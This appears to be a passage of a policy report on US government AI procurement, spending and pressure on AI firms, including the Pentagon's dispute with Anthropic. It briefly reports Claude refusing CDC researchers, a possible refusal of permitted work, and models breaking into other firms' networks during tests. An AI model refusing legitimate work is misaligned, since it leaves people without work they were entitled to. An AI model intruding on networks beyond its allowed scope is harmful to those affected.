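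The Pentagon published no prices. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had given almost no contractual details. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reported that Google confirmed its agreement exists but did not describe it, and that the agreement deals with adjusting Google's safety settings and filters at the government's request.

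These terms help clarify who controls the models, which the 2025 notices leave open. The government does not appear to own any of them, and the companies still sell them to other customers. The Pentagon negotiated mainly over what it may do with its copy. OpenAI kept some limits, which it listed in July as bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company building an atomic bomb would be unlikely to keep such limits on its use.

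### GenAI.mil, the military's chatbot

Most people in the department access commercial AI through GenAI.mil, a website for unclassified work that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon announced in February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT, but did not do so until 31 August, when it also added Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department had also planned to add Claude until the dispute.

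GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users at its launch to 1.5 million by June, according to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. She called them daily users, which is probably a mistake, because other reports count "unique users", which include anyone who logged in even once. One of these, MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, gave a figure of one million in February. The total was almost 1.7 million at the start of July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Growth over the summer was slow, and the total was just over that at the end of August, when more than half of the department's roughly three million personnel had tried the site.

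A Navy memorandum in January made GenAI.mil the required platform for generative AI on sensitive unclassified work in the Navy and Marine Corps, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Because some users had no choice, user numbers are weak evidence of whether people find the site useful.

How they use it is better evidence. Pentagon and OpenAI officials intend the ChatGPT version for planning, policy, logistics and administration, not combat. The department's best example is an Army corps that used the site to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Military Times reported from congressional testimony that nine writers finished in six weeks, while the work usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The figures are the department's own, and nobody seems to have compared the order's quality with that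 of orders written the usual way.

In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous American official described paying for Claude at home and doing in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, could not read the official's email or be used to build agents. This is one person's account, but if a private subscription is better than what the Pentagon supplies, that is odd for a government that thinks it is in a race for a decisive weapon.

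### Nearly free licences for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies paid even less for AI. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, made agreements with AI companies under a program called OneGov. GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*. xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months, according to Fortune (2025), which also listed OpenAI as having a deal. GSA kept the terms short so that no single model would dominate.

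The low prices saved the government money, and the companies had a commercial reason to accept them because an agency is more likely to pay for a chatbot later once its employees have built their routines around it. Google's 47-cent rate was due to end on 30 September 2026, according to *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft. In October GSA and Anthropic replaced the $1 offer with usage-based pricing at a 40 percent discount, with no minimum spending, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

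Anthropic estimated that the new deal could save the government $1 billion. At a 40 percent discount, the government would save that much on usage worth $2.5 billion at full price, and Anthropic would receive $1.5 billion. Business Today does not give the period the estimate covers, and agencies may use far less. But if the estimate is even roughly right, ordinary office use could bring Anthropic several times the maximum value of its lost military contract.

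These licences are the clearest case of the government acting as though AI were a general-purpose technology. They give as many employees as possible access to the same product, at a price any agency can afford. But they are weak evidence about the Pentagon, because GSA buys software for the whole government and has no role in military planning.

### The contracts beside revenue and bomb racks

The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $10 billion when the company signed. The contract's $200 million ceiling equaled 2 percent of that, or about a week of sales, and the first obligation equaled less than two hours of sales. For Anthropic, which Fortune expected to earn at least $18 billion in 2026, the obligation equaled about an hour of sales. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported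 that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. That was more than 400 times the contract's ceiling, and the company was still on the Pentagon's blacklist at the time.

On the day of the Anthropic, Google and xAI awards, the Navy ordered 31 sets of bomb racks for the P-8A, a submarine-hunting aircraft, for $34.4 million, or about $1.1 million a set. Canada and Germany are paying for some of them. The money obligated to OpenAI would have bought fewer than two sets, and the money obligated to all four AI companies together would have bought seven.

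The Navy's order also obligated the full price at signing, partly because budget rules generally require the Pentagon to commit the whole cost of equipment at once but let it fund research in steps. Even so, an organization that places a routine $34 million order for bomb racks could have put much more than $8 million into AI prototypes if it had thought them urgent.

### Why the contracts may matter more than their size

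Anthropic is the best example of a small contract with large consequences. Public records show that the Pentagon had obligated about $2 million to the company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", which he called a mistake. He said about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models in the roughly six months since the designation, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He also said that users of Maven preferred ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, but he was defending his own decision. His account of the dependence is more believable because it was unflattering to the department.

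The military depended on Claude more than the contract alone would suggest because it also used Claude inside other companies' products, including Palantir's. Maven's operators may depend on a model that the Pentagon never bought directly. This is probably why Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, focuses so heavily on vendors that could disable a system.

The contracts also give the Pentagon early knowledge of AI risks. According to a passage quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies can help the department understand the risks of their next models "to avoid strategic surprise". This is the closest the published terms come to the superweapon view. An official who feared a sudden jump in AI would want warning from the people most likely to cause it, and $2 million is a small price for that. An obvious weakness is that the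 companies giving the advice also sell the models. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI engineer, doubted that companies whose models had broken into other firms' networks during tests were fit to help build safeguards.

The companies may also influence the department. Engineers who build a department's first AI tools help decide which tasks it gives to AI, and a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without competition. Biddle quoted Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, who said the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance and targeting.

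All of this could be true even if the Pentagon did not expect a superweapon. It would also struggle if its email provider left, and large companies routinely ask software suppliers about future products. Ordinary procurement also explains most of the other evidence, including the several competing vendors, the modest changes to commercial models, and the low initial prices. No published term makes a model exclusive to the government or requires a company to put military work ahead of work for other customers. Someone who expected one of these models to decide a war would surely have asked for at least one of those terms, though the redactions could conceal such a clause.

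The classified agreements are harder to categorize, because the government is using the same models for intelligence and combat planning. They still fit the general-purpose view, but would fit the superweapon view better if the Pentagon had secured stronger models than the companies sell to others, or earlier access. OpenAI does offer custom models for national security "on a limited basis", but it has not published what they can do.

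### What contract data leave out

Published contract data reliably show that the Pentagon made a particular award, roughly when, and how much money it obligated under that award number. They are much less reliable for estimating the military's total spending on frontier AI, and the errors mostly make the estimate too low.

The Pentagon can also buy frontier AI through intermediaries. If Palantir buys access to a model and includes it in Maven, the federal record shows a payment to Palantir rather than to the model's developer. Google received a $3.7 million order in September 2025 through the Pentagon's shared cloud contract, according to HigherGov's *W519TC25FA214*. That is more than the Pentagon had obligated under Google's prototype agreement, but the published description doesn't show whether any of it paid for AI. OpenAI also had a $3.5 million contract with U.S. Cyber Command, according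 to Poulson. That contract was worth more than the Pentagon had obligated under OpenAI's "$200 million" award, which drew far more attention.

The Pentagon delays the release of its contract data by 90 days, so obligations made in the autumn of 2026 may not appear until 2027. Poulson also reported that public records of other transaction agreements are becoming less complete. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, found that it is hard to obtain even basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how well they work.

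The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that nine AI-linked firms had more than $5.8 billion set aside for their defense work in one fiscal year. It chose firms that had won recent CDAO awards or owned large stakes in companies that had. The total covers all of those firms' work for the department, so it cannot serve as an estimate of spending on frontier models. Spending on those models lies somewhere between the $8 million in the 2025 notices and a total of this size.

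Classified contracts do not appear in the public lists, so a secret agreement to train a special model could exist. Outsiders would learn little about it, since even the publicly known agreements of 1 May have undisclosed prices. Company accounts may become a partial check, because American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when one customer provides a tenth or more of its revenue, and they treat the federal government as one customer. For Anthropic, the threshold would be about $1.8 billion, based on the $18 billion in revenue that Fortune expected for 2026. A secret contract on the scale of the Manhattan Project would exceed that threshold, but one worth a few hundred million dollars would not.

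## Public spending on AI beside the Manhattan Project, Apollo and private investment

The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies are a small part of federal spending on AI, which can also include research grants, drones and chip factories. Depending on which of these a writer counts, the total can look larger than the cost of the Manhattan Project or close to nothing.

### What the two earlier projects cost

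The figures for the two historical programs come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The 2026 prices in the table are rough estimates that assume prices have risen by about half since 2008.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo moon program |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942 to 1946 | 1960 to 1973 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
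| Cost in 2008 prices | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Cost in 2026 prices (estimate) | About $33 billion | About $150 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak share of gross domestic product (GDP) | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Stated peak year | 1946 | 1966 |

Manhattan Project spending probably peaked before 1946. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944 as the peak year and puts spending through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, which leaves only about $300 million for 1946. The percentages also suggest an earlier peak. If peak-year spending was 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP, then federal spending was about 40 percent of GDP, as it was in 1944 and 1945. By 1946 it had fallen to about a quarter. The 0.4 percent figure looks sound.

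Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to factories. Brookings estimates that the uranium plants at Oak Ridge accounted for 63 percent of spending through 1945 and the plutonium works at Hanford for 21 percent, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, accounted for 4 percent. The closest equivalent today would be spending on chips, data centers and power plants, which far exceeds spending on AI researchers' salaries.

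The Manhattan Project ended up costing about 15 times its first estimate, which was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Carl Coe, the Energy Department's chief of staff, likewise told FedScoop that the Genesis Mission's total was "a bigger number than you can see" and that the department still had to settle the later years.

### The equal sum today

To apply the Manhattan Project's peak share to today's economy requires a figure for GDP. As Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP*, reported, federal debt held by the public was $32.2 trillion at the end of September 2026, or 100.03 percent of GDP for the fiscal year. GDP was therefore also about $32.2 trillion, a figure that UA.News' *US debt to external creditors exceeds GDP* repeats from official statistics. The calculation is:

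$32.2 trillion × 0.004 = $128.8 billion, or about $129 billion a year.

Because the 0.4 percent is rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45 percent, which would put the equivalent sum between $113 billion and $145 billion. The sum also rises with the economy. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put current-dollar GDP growth at an annual rate of 6.2 percent, which would add about $8 billion a year.

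Other reasonable methods give smaller answers. One percent of federal spending, which was about $7 trillion in fiscal 2025, would be $70 billion. The average year of the Manhattan Project gives almost the same result. The American economy produced roughly $1 trillion over the project's five years, and the project took about 0.2 percent of that, which is about $70 billion a year in today's economy. Five such years would cost $350 billion, about ten times the $33 billion that comes from adjusting for inflation alone, because the economy has grown much faster than prices. The share of output is the better guide to how seriously a government takes a threat, because it measures how much of its resources the country gave up, while the inflation-adjusted figure measures what the project would cost to buy today.

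A decisive weapon does not have to dominate a war budget. Brookings puts spending on the atomic bomb up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 prices, compared with $64 billion for tanks.

### What the federal government spends on AI

No official total covers civilian research, defense and chips. The table gives the main items.

| Item | Enacted or in force | Requested for fiscal 2027 | What it mostly buys |
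|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research | Roughly $2 billion to $3 billion a year in the mid-2020s | No single figure | University grants and laboratory projects |
| Energy Department's AI and quantum office | Nothing | $1.2 billion | Supercomputers |
| Defense: drones and defenses against them | About $25 billion in fiscal 2026 | More than $74 billion | Uncrewed vehicles, sensors and interceptors |
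| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 | Up to $54.6 billion | Drones and the software that directs them |
| Defense: "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" | No matching line | $102.5 billion | A mixture, including autonomy |
| CHIPS Act | $52.7 billion over five years from 2022 | None | Chip factories and chip research |
| Prototypes from four frontier AI companies | Just under $8 million obligated in 2025 | Not published | Existing models adapted for military use |

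#### Civilian research

The government's tallies of civilian AI research depend on whether they count projects that use AI without trying to improve it. Even the higher figure, $3 billion, is about 2 percent of the $129 billion that would match the Manhattan Project's peak share. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer proposed raising non-defense spending on AI to at least $32 billion a year, which would have brought civilian spending to a quarter of that peak share. Congress did not do so.

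#### Defense

Under Biden, the Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion a year for AI. Trump's fiscal 2026 request included the Pentagon's first separate line for autonomy, $13.4 billion, of which about $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft. Congress votes money by program, not by technology, so no enacted figure matches that line exactly. The best available figure comes indirectly from ExecutiveGov, which reported that the $74 billion requested for drones and counter-drone technology in 2027 was triple the 2026 level, implying about $25 billion for 2026.

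The largest increase is in funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in 2025. The group is to replace Replicator, an earlier program for fielding cheap drones in large numbers. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon wanted up to $54.6 billion for it in 2027, more than 240 times as much.

The $102.5 billion comes from the Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*, which divides a $350 billion request into eight sections. "Mandatory" here means money that Congress would provide outside the yearly spending bills. The Office of Management and Budget included the $350 billion in a total defense request of $1.5 trillion, compared with about $1 trillion for 2026. It put the Pentagon's ordinary budget at $1.1 trillion.

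Republicans planned to pass the mandatory part through reconciliation, without Democratic votes. By late October that looked doubtful, and according to Rosenberg and Rainey, defense officials were working on a plan closer to $1.1 trillion. The ordinary budget alone is that size, so most or all of the $102.5 billion could disappear. The Pentagon does not have any of the money listed for 2027 in the table.

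These three defense lines also overlap. A drone bought by the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group belongs in the drone total, and probably in the "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" section as well. Adding the three requests gives $231 billion, well above the $129 billion benchmark, but counts many of the same drones two or three times. The lines can't be separated without the Pentagon's detailed budget books, so it is safest to use one at a time.

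Very little of this pays for frontier models. Most of a drone's price goes on its frame, motor, radio, sensors and warhead, and its AI is usually a small program for steering or recognizing targets. One official speaking to DefenseScoop about the spending pointed to Ukraine, where drones already fight other drones, and to the need to do this cheaply and in large numbers. The Pentagon is thus trying to catch up on a weapon that both sides in that war already use.

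The drone request is still important evidence about frontier AI because it shows that the administration will ask Congress for a very large sum when it considers a technology urgent. It requested $54.6 billion for one drone organization that was about a year old, but made no comparable public request for a frontier model under government control. Reluctance in Congress may explain why agencies did not receive such money, but not why the White House did not ask for it. Secrecy could explain that, as could a belief that companies will build the models anyway.

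#### Chips

Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion in incentives for factories and $11 billion for research. It also created a tax credit worth 25 percent of a company's investment in chip manufacturing, which the 2025 tax and spending law raised to 35 percent. The $52.7 billion doesn't include the credit, whose cost depends on how much companies invest.

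Chips from these factories also go into cars, phones and missiles, so calling the whole sum AI spending would be misleading. Spread over five years, it comes to about $10 billion a year, and companies receive much of it only when they reach construction milestones. Some of it later became the government's stake in Intel, so the Treasury could recover part of the money.

### What private companies spend

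Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta account for much of the private money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks their capital spending, meaning what they pay for long-lasting assets such as buildings, servers and chips. In January 2026 the four planned to spend more than $640 billion over the year. The planned total was about $725 billion on a spring count, up to $745 billion in July, and $720 billion to $740 billion by the end of October. *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same October range.

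The middle of that range, $730 billion, is about 2.3 percent of American GDP, more than five times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. At that rate, the four companies spend $129 billion about every nine weeks.

Spending so far is on course to meet those plans. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion in the first nine months, while a Turkish financial report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, gives $496.7 billion, 93 percent more than a year earlier. The difference may arise because some counts include leases and others don't. Amazon spent the most, $175.7 billion, followed by Alphabet with $132 billion, Microsoft with about $106 billion and Meta with $83.1 billion.

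These totals overstate American investment in AI because they include Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and buildings in other countries. But Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that most of the third-quarter money went on chips and server sites. Even if only a third of the $730 billion paid for AI in the United States, that third would be nearly twice the $129 billion benchmark.

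Private totals can also count some money twice. When OpenAI rents computing from Microsoft, its payments partly cover what Microsoft spent on the data center, so adding AI companies' computing bills to cloud companies' capital spending gives too high a total.

#### Stargate

Stargate is the best-known attempt to give private AI investment a national purpose. Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, with the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was another initial funder. The partners said they would invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Trump offered no federal money, but said he would use emergency declarations to help the project, mainly with getting electricity.

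At $125 billion a year, Stargate would almost exactly match the Manhattan Project's peak share and sustain it for four years. But the $500 billion was an intention that depended on the partners raising the money, not a budget. The ownership is also hard to reconcile with the superweapon view, because a president who thought the data centers would produce a decisive weapon would have had reason to keep out a foreign state's investment company, even one from a friendly country. Foreign capital fits better with promoting an industry, where a president would count it as an achievement.

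### How large a training run a national project could afford

In July 2025, the research institute Epoch AI published *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). It estimates that a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale. The model would be about 10,000 times the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 500 times that of the largest model at the time of the estimate.

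Two separate estimates are based on a hypothetical project that the government starts, that pools private companies' computing, and that spends a share of GDP similar to what the Manhattan Project or Apollo spent at its peak.

In one scenario, the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, about 80 percent of it on hardware. Each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year than the year before. The project then runs the chips for 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical capacity, for a total of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

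The other estimate starts from the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Berg and Ho projected that its sales to American customers would average about $230 billion a year, and assumed that one project could use nearly all of the chips. By the end of 2027 the project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip when the boom began. Running them for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

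The $244 billion is 0.8 percent of GDP, the share Berg and Ho took from NASA's whole budget at the peak of Apollo. The Congressional Research Service's 0.4 percent covers only Apollo, which took $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, so the difference in scope explains at least part of the gap. If spending matched the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent of GDP, or $122 billion a year when Berg and Ho wrote, the first estimate would halve to about 6 × 10²⁸, still nearly 3,000 times the figure for GPT-4.

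Berg and Ho thought such a project could get enough electricity. The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and 7.4 gigawatts of it might cost about $8 billion, which left plenty of money to pay for faster construction. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first.

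Berg and Ho were more cautious about timing. A run this size usually needs smaller trial runs first, and money cannot shorten all of these. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and large government purchases could push up prices. Berg and Ho estimated what the money could buy if supply and political conditions were favorable, and did not predict that the project would happen.

Private spending has since grown past the sums in Berg and Ho's model. The four companies spent $113 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $207 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua. If just a third of their $730 billion for the year went to AI hardware in the United States, they would exceed the $230 billion a year that Berg and Ho projected for the whole country. A new federal program at the Manhattan Project's share would equal about 18 percent of what the four companies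 already spend.

### Three measures, three verdicts

The result of the comparison depends on the unit. The table uses two federal counts. The broad count, about $38 billion a year, combines civilian research, the 2026 drone money and a fifth of the CHIPS Act. The narrow count, $3 billion, covers only civilian AI research.

| Measure | Manhattan Project | Broad federal count | Narrow federal count | Four companies, 2026 |
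|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sum against the project's full cost in today's prices ($33 billion) | – | More than the whole project, every year | A tenth | 22 times |
| Share of output | 0.4% at its peak | 0.12% | 0.01% | 2.3% |
| Share of all investment in the technology | Nearly all | About 5% | Less than 1% | About 95% or more |

In dollars, Washington spends more each year on AI, drones and chips than the whole Manhattan Project cost. The comparison is not very informative, because the economy is much larger than in 1944 and most of today's spending goes to things that would exist without frontier AI.

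As a share of GDP, the broad count of public AI spending is less than a third of the Manhattan Project's peak. If Congress approved the full $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy, that alone would equal 0.32 percent of 2026 GDP, about four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's peak. It would be the first AI-related federal program on that scale, but it would mostly be a drone program, and by late October Congress looked unlikely to approve it.

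The federal share of all investment differs most between the two periods. The government paid for nearly all of the work on the bomb, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the government was also the customer for both the bomb and the moon program. Companies had no market for either. AI companies have hundreds of millions of users and can raise money because investors expect future sales. A small federal share was therefore likely whatever officials believed, so this measure is the weakest test of their beliefs.

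None of these counts includes secret programs or the models that the Pentagon buys through companies such as Palantir. Including them could raise the narrow count several times over without changing the conclusion about share of GDP. The government did hide much more during World War II. In February 1944, congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the bomb gave War Department officials what amounted to a "blank check". But the government was then spending about 40 percent of GDP, mostly on the war, and today an extra $129 billion would equal roughly an eighth of the defense budget.

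### Does private money make a public program pointless?

A public program may look like a waste if companies already spend more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak share. It would compete with them for the same Nvidia chips and the same small group of researchers, and push up prices for everyone. An official who held the superweapon view could accept this argument and conclude that private money was already funding the country's crash program.

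The objection is strong against spending more on the same things. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity, according to Fitzgerald. When supply is the limit rather than money, the USCC's proposed DX rating might speed up a favored project more than another $10 billion would, because it would move that project to the front of the queue.

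But the companies' money is split between competitors. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling American computing in one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. That could bring the next scale of model forward by about a year without any extra spending. Companies also use many of their chips to answer customers' requests, and no single investor can order all the companies to stop for 100 days to train one model.

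Investors can also lose patience. After the third-quarter results, the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value, according to Finance.ua. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in during the quarter, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027 and run about $163 billion short of cash. Over the first nine months of 2026, five companies sold $218 billion in bonds. Most companies still plan to spend more. SpaceX, for example, intends to raise its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

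If private AI spending stopped, a government that expected a superweapon would have to replace the money quickly, and neither the Energy Department nor the Pentagon has the budget to do so. Officials who are content to rely on private money are betting on the stock market as well as on the technology. That is a normal risk when the goal is to promote an industry, but officials who thought national survival was at stake would want at least a plan for public funding to take over.

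Private investment also leaves the companies in control of the finished systems. A government that wanted control of them, or security as tight as at Los Alamos, would have to pay for it or compel it. Secure sites, cleared staff and a government-owned copy of a frontier model would cost far less than $129 billion a year, so a modest federal budget spent on them would be compatible with the superweapon view. The 2027 requests, however, put far more money into drones than into these things. Pooling the companies' chips would cost the Treasury even less if the president used legal powers instead of buying them, and the effort would then barely appear in the budget.

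## Government power over AI companies: pressure, testing, ownership stakes and chip exports

The government can influence AI companies at little cost to the Treasury by threatening a supplier, testing a model, taking shares in a chipmaker or deciding who may buy its chips. Seven such actions since 2025 are relevant to the tests of compulsion, ownership, security and sales to rivals. The table shows which view of AI each action fits better. "Either" means officials with either view might do the same thing, and a dash means the action has little relevance to the test.

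| Action | Compulsion | Ownership | Security | Sales to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute with Anthropic | Superweapon for the threat of seizure, either for the ban | General-purpose | Either | – |
| Order of 2 June 2026 on frontier models | General-purpose | General-purpose | Leans superweapon | – |
| White House accord | General-purpose | General-purpose | General-purpose | – |
| Super Intelligence Force | Too early to judge | – | Either | – |
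| Stake in Intel | Either | General-purpose | Either | – |
| Federal land and permits | General-purpose | General-purpose | Either | – |
| H20 and H200 chips for China | – | – | – | General-purpose |

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

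These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used its model. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's chatbot site, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause for every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated some kinds of surveillance that AI made possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

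On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not help during that time. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. The Treasury, the State Department and others stopped using Claude within days. The National Nuclear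 Security Administration ordered teams to pause work that used it.

#### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws on 3 March. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Military procurement law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
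| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Designation permanently blocked | Designation in force |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote the four-page justification for the designation on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later abandoned the claim that the company could access a model already installed on military systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI models. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

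The appeals court majority needed less evidence because the supply chain act does not require hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. They relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the government claimed that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin had considered both and thought them weak evidence. The researchers were using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the operation when talking to a software vendor, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

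The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

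On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

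The Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 20 November, Michael was asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude and said it did not for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of reporting on his CNBC interview. He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which goes beyond the two restrictions in the court record.

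#### Seizing a capability or punishing a supplier

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is the closest any official has publicly come to the state control that Aschenbrenner forecast. It would have forced a company to hand over a leading model on the government's terms. Hegseth also had a pressing military reason. Adevărul reported that Claude had been part of the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and the Pentagon used it in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. On one reading, Hegseth expected AI to decide wars, so he could not let a company choose which orders its model might serve, and he was establishing state command over the weapon while it was still fairly weak.

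Hegseth instead carried out the threat that gave the military less access to Claude. A government that thought Claude was vital and irreplaceable would have compelled Anthropic to supply it, or accepted the two restrictions until it had a substitute. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and the Pentagon moved most of its classified work to them by September. He also left Anthropic free to train new models and sell them to almost anyone else.

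The evidence therefore fits punishment much better than seizure. The two courts disagreed about whether Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for its criticism or excluding a supplier that refused his terms, but in both accounts he was a customer dealing with a supplier. Barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic is harder to explain as ordinary procurement, because it did nothing to make military software safer. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company.

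Thayer (2026) made the best case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, he argued that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but it does not explain a ban covering agencies that have nothing to do with war.

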